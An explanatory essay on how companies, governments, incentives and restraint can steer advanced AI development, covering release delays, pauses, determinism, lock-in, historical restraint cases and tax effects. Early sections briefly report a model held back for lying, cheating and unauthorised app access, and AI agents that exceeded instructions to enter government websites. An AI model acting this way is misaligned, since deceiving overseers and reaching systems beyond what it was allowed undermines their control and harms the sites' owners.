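# Can Advanced AI Be Steered? How Institutions, Corporate Incentives and Restraint Shape AI Development

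## What it means to steer AI development

A handful of companies build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), training large models on specialised chips and selling access to them. The trajectory of AI is which systems they build, in what order, how fast and for what uses. Steering means deliberately changing its direction or speed. Executives, officials, investors and protesters all attempt this, with very unequal means, and they disagree on whether AI development should speed up, slow down or in some respects stop.

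Much of the steering happens in decisions about release dates. Suppose a developer has a stronger model ready, but its safety team has seen it do things nobody asked for and wants three more months to find out why. Meanwhile, a rival is about to release its own model. The developer can release now and give its customers a model with these faults, or wait and risk losing customers to a rival model that has the same ones.

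In September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. It had launched one new model early that month and two more the week before, and it planned to release Astra in October, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, describes the decision as a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI would not release the model at all.

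### Who can move the date

In the three-month case, at least eight parties could tip the decision.

- Staff know the model best. They can argue, refuse, go public or leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), quit the industry in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* recounts. That July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, should that ever become necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
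- The chief executive usually makes the call.
- The board of directors can overrule or replace the chief executive, though how freely depends on who owns the company and what its charter allows.
- Investors pay for the next model. They can withhold the money or sell their shares.
- Customers can go to the rival, or demand safeguards before they buy.
- Suppliers of chips, above all Nvidia, decide who gets scarce hardware first.
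- Regulators can require tests and, where the law gives them the power, block a release. Some arrangements ask for less. The safety accord that Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed with the White House in September 2026 is voluntary and relies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".
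- Foreign states weigh on the decision without taking part in it, because a government that fears losing its lead will hesitate to slow its own companies.

The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* has a longer list, with universities, standard-setting bodies, international organisations, campaigners and the press.

### Direction and speed

In its narrower sense, steering AI development means changing its direction, which is what developers build or what they build it for. The wider sense also includes changing its speed, or how soon the same systems arrive, because a delay often makes room for a change of direction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the narrower sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that the field has to steer in the right direction and also slow down enough to do so safely.

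A single decision can affect both the direction and the speed of AI development. In recent months Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that train and run its models to work on security, monitoring and alignment (getting a model to follow its users' intentions and human values). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 others in November 2026. These moves change what the company works on, and presumably slow its next model because fewer people are building it.

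Rules can simply slow AI development, or they can also steer it towards safety. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes two options that Amodei has floated. One limits the computing power that goes into AI research and development. The other forbids developers to train or deploy a new model until they have built safeguards to match. The second option lets whoever solves the safety problem first move first, whereas a plain limit delays careful and careless developers equally. It therefore encourages developers to work on safety, which is roughly why Amodei prefers it. However, somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which is harder than counting chips. Amodei suggests that new legislation could give a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the power to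 decide when a pause is warranted.

### Three readings of "human-centred"

In a human-centred outcome, people stay in control of AI, benefit from it widely and have a say in its use. Amodei (2026) addresses all three goals in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He lists loss of control among the main risks, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". A decision can serve one of these goals at the expense of the others.

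Anthropic, for example, announced on November 30, 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them has the model. Both measures serve control, but the delay also postpones whatever good the model would do. Amodei knows what such a wait can mean, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The company made the decision itself, and the public had no say in it.

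Karpf (2026) had objected on this ground two months earlier in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, when Amodei first called for a slower pace and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed the idea. He asked who should set the pace and whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race it proposed to slow. A public vote would not remove the conflict, however. Voters might well want the new model now, in which case having a say would conflict with staying in control. Amodei argues that a slower pace would give the public more time to deliberate, but this helps only if somebody then asks the public what it thinks.

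### What it takes to build a frontier model

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights as the model works through huge amounts of text, code and practice tasks. A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability, needs compute (specialised chips and time on them), money to pay for it, and researchers who can get more out of each chip.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) put rough numbers on three trends of the past decade. Hardware improvements have raised the compute that a dollar buys by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and spending on hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 a year. The product is 11.25, which the researchers round down to 10. The combined effect is as if developers had ten times as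 many of the same chips each year as the year before. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that their total is at the low end of published estimates.

By these figures, no single party could stop the growth in effective compute alone. If investors stopped raising their spending, better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year. If chips also stopped improving, better algorithms alone would multiply it by 3 each year, at least until researchers ran short of compute for their experiments.

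The main American developers in December 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), leaders of all five and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended the White House meeting that produced the September accord. The foreign rivals that worry American officials are Chinese.

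These companies increasingly use their own models to do AI research. The models write code, run experiments and prepare training data, which makes the research go faster. The next systems then come sooner and are more capable, and developers can run more of them, which speeds up the research again. This loop, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building more capable AI, is called recursive self-improvement.

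How far the loop can run depends on how its gains compound. In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Genewein and colleagues discuss a more extreme possibility, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. In a simple version, the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. These intervals add up to two years, so mathematically the quantity becomes infinite by then. Real systems hit limits long before that, and the curve flattens into an S. Genewein and colleagues say the limits for AI research are unknown because its automation has only just begun.

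Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He sees results that outsiders do not, but he also runs a company whose value rises when people believe such claims. If he is right, the people steering AI have less time. Three months of testing takes up a quarter of the gap between models when a new generation arrives once a year, but would span three generations if one arrived every month.

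### Restraint and its forms

An institution is a lasting set of rules about who may decide what, together with the people who apply them. Examples include boards of directors, courts, and safety policies that staff follow in practice. An incentive is anything that makes a choice more or less attractive to whoever is making it. Restraint means choosing not to build or release something, or delaying it, when one could do it now, so a company that lacks the chips to build a system is not showing restraint.

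Incentives often favour going ahead, but they can also favour waiting. Anthropic's shares had been trading for eleven days when it announced its six-week delay, and Nolan reported that they rose about 7% when the market opened. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption were circulating that same weekend, and buyers excited by them would also have pushed the price up. Amodei himself thinks hiring matters more. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

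The mildest form of restraint is pacing, which limits how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic says it will try a 14-day version itself.

A pause is a temporary stop to some or all training or release. OpenAI began one in September 2026, after disclosing that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. It stopped training its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont).

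A ban is a legal prohibition that, unlike a pause, stays in force until somebody repeals it. It can also be narrower than a pause. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Such a ban would leave developers free to build AI in other ways.

People use the words "pacing", "pause" and "ban" loosely. Headlines called Anthropic's delay of one model a pause, which was accurate for that model. For the industry, the delay amounts to pacing at most, and Amodei called pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable" in the essay announcing it. A pause that ends on a condition instead of a date will work like a ban if developers never meet the condition.

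### Four questions for any arrangement

Four questions help to test any arrangement for steering AI, whether it is a board, a law or a treaty: who can see a danger, who wants to act on it, who has the power to act, and does that power last when acting requires sacrifices?

OpenAI's own researchers saw the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra, but customers couldn't because the model was still inside the company. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer, allow a few more people to see such problems. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access" at Anthropic.

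People can see a danger without wanting to act on it. A sales manager and a safety researcher can read the same test results, and the manager may think mostly about lost sales that quarter. An embedded evaluator has less reason to think about sales, but may lack the power to act. Amodei gives such evaluators the tasks of checking that the company keeps its commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment, but not the task of stopping a release. An evaluator who finds something alarming therefore still depends on someone else to act.

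Power to steer AI can also shrink when using it means giving something up. In May 2026 the Trump administration had a draft order that would have given the government 90 days to review powerful new models before release, about as long as the safety team in the opening case wanted. Companies objected. Trump called off the signing and told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead over China and everyone else (Fortune, 2026). According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, he later signed a version that cut the review to 30 days, and participation is voluntary for companies.

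## Whether the path of a technology can be chosen

Trump said he did not want a safety review to get in the way of the American lead. He was drawing on a belief much older than AI, that a country holding back a technology only hands it to somebody else. The general version of this belief is technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and society has to adapt. If this is true of AI, boards, laws and treaties can change little except who develops it first.

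### What can be built will be built

Strong technological determinism is the claim that people will eventually build whatever can be built. A careful version is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom argues that progress elsewhere makes neglected projects easier, as instruments and general knowledge improve until a tiny effort is enough or somebody reaches the same capability by another route.

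Training AI is already getting less expensive as chips and algorithms improve. If they kept improving for five years at the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $540,000. A ban on such runs would then have to stop anyone with that much money, rather than just a handful of companies.

Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even though research in general continues. Anyone who wants to ban superintelligent AI permanently is relying on the second possibility.

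Even if the conjecture is true, people still have a lot to choose. It sets no dates, so it is compatible with a delay of three months or three centuries. Bostrom also thinks the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws that apply to them, and he points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

### Competition as a filter

Weak determinism is the smaller claim that competition spreads whatever gives its users an advantage. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed a mechanism for this in a 2015 paper. He explained it again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

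A new technology makes new ways of living possible, and at first any group can ignore it. Then one group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed. Its neighbours must then adopt it too or gradually lose resources to that group. After enough rounds, only the ways of living that survive economic and military competition remain, whether or not anybody wanted them. This can happen without constant war, because governments and companies can foresee what a rival might do to them and adapt beforehand.

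Dafoe's main example is Japan. Its Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan kept largely to itself for about two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, demanded trade and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Historians dispute how fully the Japanese had given up guns, but by 1853 they had clearly fallen far behind. Japan did choose its own path, but only until a country with better weapons forced it to change. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, adds that the sea gave Japan time that a country on the Asian steppe would not have had.

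The weak form is more useful than the strong one because it predicts that restraint should fail where a technology gives a rival an advantage it can use against those who abstain. It also predicts that people should have more freedom to refuse a technology that gives no such advantage.

### The view that society shapes technology

From about the 1980s, many historians and sociologists rejected determinism. They studied how particular inventions developed and found that people had argued over rival designs, many of which were abandoned. In the case of the bicycle, for example, they found no sign that it had to look the way it does. Their view is called social constructivism.

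Dafoe noticed that the scale of a study tends to predict its conclusion. Scholars who examine individual decisions mostly find that people choose a technology's path, while those who compare centuries mostly find patterns that nobody chose. He thinks both can be right at their own scale. For example, OpenAI's researchers could stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but that doesn't mean they could stop everyone from having a similar model ten years later.

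Both camps use the metaphor of a technology that opens a door but does not push anyone through it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows it from the historian Alex Roland and concludes that people choose twice, once when they invent something and again when they adopt it. Dafoe argues that military and economic competition pushes people through the door. Jedlička objects to forecasts in which society moves towards an AI catastrophe with hardly any resistance, because people who see themselves losing their jobs or their control are likely to organise, and their opposition can change what happens next.

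Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Developers could make AI inevitable in the same way if each builds it because it is sure the others will. In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston calls the inevitability argument misleading, and Dotson (2015) treats the belief that some technologies are unavoidable as a threat to democracy. Both are right that the belief suits people who are already building, but that doesn't make it false. Dafoe warns that reformers who ignore competitive pressure will spend their effort on changes that the system fully offsets.

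Thomas P. Hughes, a historian of electric power systems, reconciled the two views by arguing that constructivists describe the early years of a technology well, and determinists the later ones. Society can still shape a technology while it is young. As the technology grows, people build factories, careers and laws around it, which makes it harder to change. Hughes called this technological momentum. American cities, for instance, spread out to suit the car, so it is now hard to give them dense centres for pedestrians.

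### How an early lead becomes lock-in

Momentum can build through ordinary purchases, without anyone planning it. The economist Brian Arthur showed how in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), using a simple model of two technologies, A and B, that each become more valuable as more people adopt them. Users improve a technology by finding its faults, and some technologies work better when others have them too. For example, a track gauge is more useful to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it, as the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains.

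Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each picks whichever is worth more at that moment, counting both the natural preference and the number of people already using each technology. Suppose that for those who prefer B, the values are:

- A: 10 + 0.1 × (number of A users)
- B: 12 + 0.1 × (number of B users)

When neither technology has any users, people who prefer B value it 2 units more than A. Each extra user by which A leads narrows that gap by 0.1, so a lead of 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 users closes it. Once A leads by more than 20, even people who prefer B choose A. Those who prefer A were already choosing it, so every newcomer now takes A, its lead keeps growing, and the market has reached lock-in.

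If the two groups' preferences are equally strong, B also locks in when it leads by more than 20. Until either technology locks in, each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. One side always wins eventually, after a little over 400 adopters on average. Each starts with an even chance, but once A is ahead by 10, its chance of winning is about three in four, even if it gained that lead by luck.

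Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), gives an everyday example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Everyone ends up on the same side, but a dog running into the road at a critical moment might determine which. The technology that wins need not be the better one. If technology B would have improved faster with use than technology A, everybody could have ended up better off with B, but the market might still settle on A. The web appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* cites the QWERTY keyboard and VHS video as real cases where the inferior technology won, though economists have disputed both.

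Undoing the choice becomes more expensive with every sale. When A leads by 21, a subsidy of just over 0.1 units per person is enough to get newcomers who prefer B to choose it. At a lead of 120, the subsidy must be more than 10 units, and at 1,020 more than 100.

However, the model shows only that a path could have gone differently, not that anybody could have steered it. Arthur also assumes that every adopter must pick one of the two technologies, so the model cannot represent a society that wants neither. Nobody in the model owns a technology or sets its price, whereas AI companies do both.

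Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate how much early choices matter. The basic methods for training neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, he argues, someone was bound to try them, because any doctoral student could afford the experiment. If he is right, early decisions may determine how AI works and who controls it, but they will have changed when it arrives by a few years at most.

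### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why it is so hard to act early, even if change is easier then than later. Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). In the early stages, when people can still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

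The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains the first half of the dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on. A young technology is still changing, and its effects show only after people have deployed it widely and built it into the economy. By then the technology is hard to change, which is the second half. Arthur measures that difficulty by the subsidy needed to move adopters to a rival technology, which rises as the leading one spreads.

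AI developers have already spent enormous sums on chips and data centres, so changing course is expensive. Yet each new generation of models can do things the last one couldn't, so its effects are as hard to foresee as those of a young technology.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised societies to keep several options open, choose technologies that tolerate mistakes and avoid depending on any single one. They add that general knowledge about similar technologies may be enough to avoid the biggest errors, even when nobody can predict a particular technology's effects. A system made of many small units is also easier to redirect than one, such as frontier AI, made of a few very large units that need specialised and expensive infrastructure.

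### Five cases of restraint

The usual example of scientists restraining themselves is the moratorium on recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that researchers have joined together from different organisms. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in July they published a letter asking biologists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science* (2017), one kind gave self-copying pieces of DNA new genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other joined such pieces to DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

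The pause lasted about seven months, and at first only the opinion of colleagues enforced it. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles they adopted: researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and they should match it to the estimated risk. Later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines for the scientists it funded. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that by December 1978 the fear had faded, and the revised guidelines suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them.

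Money was at stake even then. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause, and the biotechnology company Genentech followed in 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) quotes Francis Black of Yale, who had told an earlier meeting that precautions would delay work on cancer and that "it behooves us to accept some risk". But Berg was asking his colleagues to give up certain experiments for only a few months, with the conference already scheduled, so the pause does not show that scientists would have given them up for decades.

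Efforts to restrain heritable human gene editing, which changes embryos, eggs or sperm so that children pass the changes on, began with the same steps: informal talks, a published appeal, then a conference. In 2015 an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to go ahead before the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. The US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials, and many other countries prohibit outright the use of edited embryos, eggs or sperm to start a pregnancy. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Colleagues around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The norm failed to prevent the births, but no clinic openly followed him in the years after. One reason may be that most couples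 who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by screening embryos, so there is little demand for editing. That may be changing, as an American start-up, Preventive, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to find out whether embryo editing could be made safe.

Supersonic airliners are weaker evidence of restraint than they look. The American government had backed one largely to keep up with Concorde, the British and French design, and supporters warned that cancelling it would surrender the market. Congress still cut off the money in 1971 because of the cost, the noise and fears for the ozone layer. Two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flight over the United States. The ban was easy to enforce because everyone under the flight path could hear the sonic boom. It stood for more than fifty years, until Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025. But Concorde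 burned so much fuel that only fourteen entered airline service, and they stopped flying in 2003. High costs would probably have kept supersonic travel rare even without a ban. The case does show that a country can drop out of a technological race and lose nothing if the prize turns out to be small.

Biological weapons are a harder test, because states wanted them for war. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty that bans them, took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares the conference, which individual scientists organised, with the treaty, which states negotiated. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military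 laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted to the programme in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Still, the taboo has lasted for half a century, and the United States did not restart its programme, because its nuclear weapons kept it secure even if others cheated.

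The newest case concerns mirror life. The molecules that make up proteins and DNA can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things build each from only one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned of this in *Science* and urged researchers not to create such bacteria and funders not to pay for the work. Some of them, including Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and gave it up. The warning is not legally binding, and it is only two years old. Nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it at least a decade away, so they have given up a research goal rather than a finished product. It is easiest to stop at that stage, and they seem to have managed what Collingridge thought so difficult,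 which is to see a danger clearly before anyone has a stake in the technology.

### Technologies with more money at stake

Little profit was at risk in most of these cases. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for cases with larger rewards. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects technologies that somebody could have expected to gain a lot from but did not pursue because they would have harmed others. The group has investigated three of them.

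Three potentially valuable technologies have been held back. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts its possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion, but climate scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had won approval.

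The causes of restraint differed in each case. In geoengineering, the main cause was a taboo among scientists. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years. Ethics boards held back the vaccine trials. Such boards face blame for approving a harmful trial but rarely for rejecting a useful one. With nuclear power, restraint led to more restraint. Because companies built fewer plants, they learned less about building them cheaply, and high costs then discouraged new plants.

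AI Impacts acknowledges the main weakness of this evidence. Society would have gained a great deal, but it isn't clear that any single company or government could have captured the gain. The incentive for any one of them may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. A vaccine maker had little reason to break the rules for a month's head start when it could already sell every dose it made.

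### What the cases have in common, and what AI lacks

Restraint was easier when only a few parties could act, others could see what they were doing, there was little money to be made, and those involved feared the same thing, though no case fully met all four conditions.

| Technology | Few actors | Visible activity | Weak profit motive | Shared fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes, a small research field | Mostly, through publication | At first | Yes, among most specialists |
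| Heritable gene editing | No, many clinics have the skills | Only once a child is born | So far | Yes |
| Supersonic airliners | Yes | Yes | Yes, as it turned out | Partly, mostly about noise |
| Biological weapons | Some, mainly states | No | Yes, but with military uses | Yes |
| Mirror life | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, among specialists |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Yes, for now | Partly | No | Partly |

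AI's small number of leading developers does most to make it steerable. Five American companies and a few Chinese rivals do most of the frontier work, though falling costs will let others in. A large data centre is hard to hide, but AI Impacts points out that outsiders may struggle to tell whether it is training a dangerous model or updating a search engine. Any agreement between states would have to consider whether better verification could fix this.

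Profit looks like a bigger obstacle to restraint for AI than for any case in the table. AI Impacts expects AI developers to capture more of their technology's value than the builders of nuclear plants or geoengineering projects could. It also doubts that a taboo would work as it did for geoengineering, because so many researchers have already staked their careers on AI. Thousands of people in the industry fear AI to some degree, and the heads of several companies say they do too. But they disagree about what to do, and many American officials fear China's progress more than American companies' models.

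AI may also leave less room for failure. To someone worried about nuclear waste, two power stations are roughly twice as bad as one, so a rule that prevents most of them prevents most of the harm. But AI Impacts notes that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a treaty that worked only as well as the Biological Weapons Convention, which one large country secretly violated for years, would fail.

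### Whether these cases were picked for success

A sceptic can object that the list proves little, because people remember technologies as restrained only when restraint worked. AI Impacts looks for technologies that somebody declined to pursue, so its list cannot show how often restraint succeeds. Measuring that would require a list of every technology that people proposed to hold back, including the ones they went on to build.

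The objection is fair, but one good counterexample, however it was found, is enough to disprove the strongest claims of inevitability, such as the claim that nobody ever gives up a valuable technology. It wouldn't disprove Bostrom's conjecture, but only because the conjecture sets no deadline. Some of the evidence also comes from comparing countries rather than selecting successful cases. France and Italy had access to the same nuclear technology, but France built many reactors while Italy banned them, so national politics can greatly affect how far a technology spreads.

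Selection can also make restraint look rarer than it is. When a company quietly drops a project, there is usually no product or scandal for historians to write about. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, observe that outsiders have little insight into how developers decide whether to build an AI system. There may be many small acts of restraint that nobody has counted.

The hydrogen bomb is the most instructive failure of restraint. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to rush to develop one, and some members called the bomb a weapon of genocide. Very few countries could have built it, everyone could detect a test, nobody stood to make a fortune from it, and many people feared it. On all four features it looked easier to stop than AI does now. But the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb,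 and in January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union had its own by 1955. Dafoe's mechanism predicts this outcome when a rival could use the technology against whoever abstains, and many governments now see AI as that kind of technology.

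## How profit, taxes and customers set the direction of AI

Governments ordered the hydrogen bomb, but AI developers have to find customers for what they build, and this influences what they build next. The economic theory of directed technical change holds that firms invent what they expect to be profitable, and that profitability depends on prices, taxes and the size of the market. If the theory is right, a government can change the direction of AI by changing what is profitable, without ordering anyone to build or stop building anything.

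### How inventors follow the market

Britain's cotton mills depended on the American South until the Civil War, when the Union navy blockaded Southern ports. The mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines could not handle, and inventors patented many new spinning technologies. There was no similar rise in patents for weaving, which the change of cotton did not affect. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, cites the episode as evidence that inventors focus on technologies whose market has grown.

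Scarce labour has a similar effect. When the United States ended a programme that had brought in about half a million Mexican farm workers, farms bought machines instead of raising wages. Acemoglu found the same pattern in patents from 66 countries between 1986 and 2015. Where ageing made younger workers scarcer, inventors turned towards automation. Each 1% rise in the ratio of older to younger workers was associated with a rise of about 1.1% in automation patents relative to other patents.

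Part of this response comes from path dependence, because each advance in a field makes the next one easier. In Acemoglu's model, the long-run shift for each 1% change in the market is

(σ − 1) ÷ (1 − δσ)

where σ measures how easily one technology can replace the other, and δ measures the strength of path dependence. He estimates σ at 1.69 and δ at 0.23, which gives 0.69 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.1. Without path dependence, δ would be 0 and the shift only 0.69. A modest tax or subsidy can therefore move invention further than its size suggests, provided it lasts.

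### Replacing workers or assisting them

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, imagine an airline choosing between two AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One uses cameras and sensors to guide a worker with no special training through each repair. The other helps a trained mechanic by suggesting tests, filling in paperwork and generating practice cases. Both keep the planes flying, but the first makes a mechanic's training worthless. The economists call the second kind pro-worker AI, meaning AI that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

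In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson explained that the difference affects power as well as pay. If a machine can fully imitate a worker, the worker has no bargaining power and the machine's owner gets the income and makes the decisions, but a worker whom the machine assists is still indispensable and can claim a share. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson made the historical case in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*. Early textile factories enriched their owners for decades while British workers' wages hardly rose. Wages grew once railways and other industries had created new kinds of work and workers had won the right to organise.

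None of this proves that firms automate too much, since they may choose automation because it works better. The economists must also explain why firms would choose it even when it works worse, and they offer several reasons.

One reason firms may automate too much is that they do not pay for the harm to the people they lay off. Acemoglu assumes that a displaced worker loses about 15% of earnings, and calculates that the best mix of automation and other technologies would include 18% less automation than the market produces. Yet he puts the cost to society at only about 1% of consumption, or 0.2% if half of workers would suffer no such loss. These figures describe factory automation before 2016, so they are a poor guide to the size of the problem with AI.

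Bargaining power also affects which technologies firms choose. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, show that firms will choose a less productive technology if it makes their workers easier to replace. Suppose a factory produces $100 of goods, of which skilled workers get $60 and the owners $40. A new machine lowers output to $95 but means unskilled workers can do the job, so wages fall to $45 and the owners keep $50. The owners will buy the machine because they gain $10, even though total output falls by $5.

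Researchers' ambitions may also matter. The leading AI companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A company with that goal will tend to treat AI that assists workers as a step toward AI that replaces them. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) finds, in a general model of research, that markets can also crowd researchers into the problems that pay best and lead them to tackle those problems too early.

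### How taxes can tip the choice

Suppose a task costs society 100 if a worker does it and 110 if software does it. The worker is the better choice for society, but the firm also has to count taxes. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated the effective US tax rate at about 25.5% on labour, compared with about 10% on software and equipment in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. With software taxed at 5%, the firm pays 125.5 for the worker and 115.5 for the software. It therefore saves 10 by automating, even though the task now costs society 10 more. At these rates, the firm would prefer software until its pre-tax cost reached about 119.5.

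Adding the rates in this way understates the gap. The 25.5% is a share of the whole pay package, so an employer must spend about 134 (100 ÷ 0.745) for a worker to take home 100. The tax on software applies only to the return left after depreciation, and software loses nearly a quarter of its value each year, so a 5% rate raises 110 to only about 111.

Congress has since cut the tax on software further. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) puts the rate on a corporation's new software at 1.8% and on equipment at 3.3%, because a 2025 law permanently lets firms deduct the full cost at once. In the simple version of the example, the software now costs 112. The rate for research and development is −47.2%, so the government subsidises it, though safety research presumably qualifies too.

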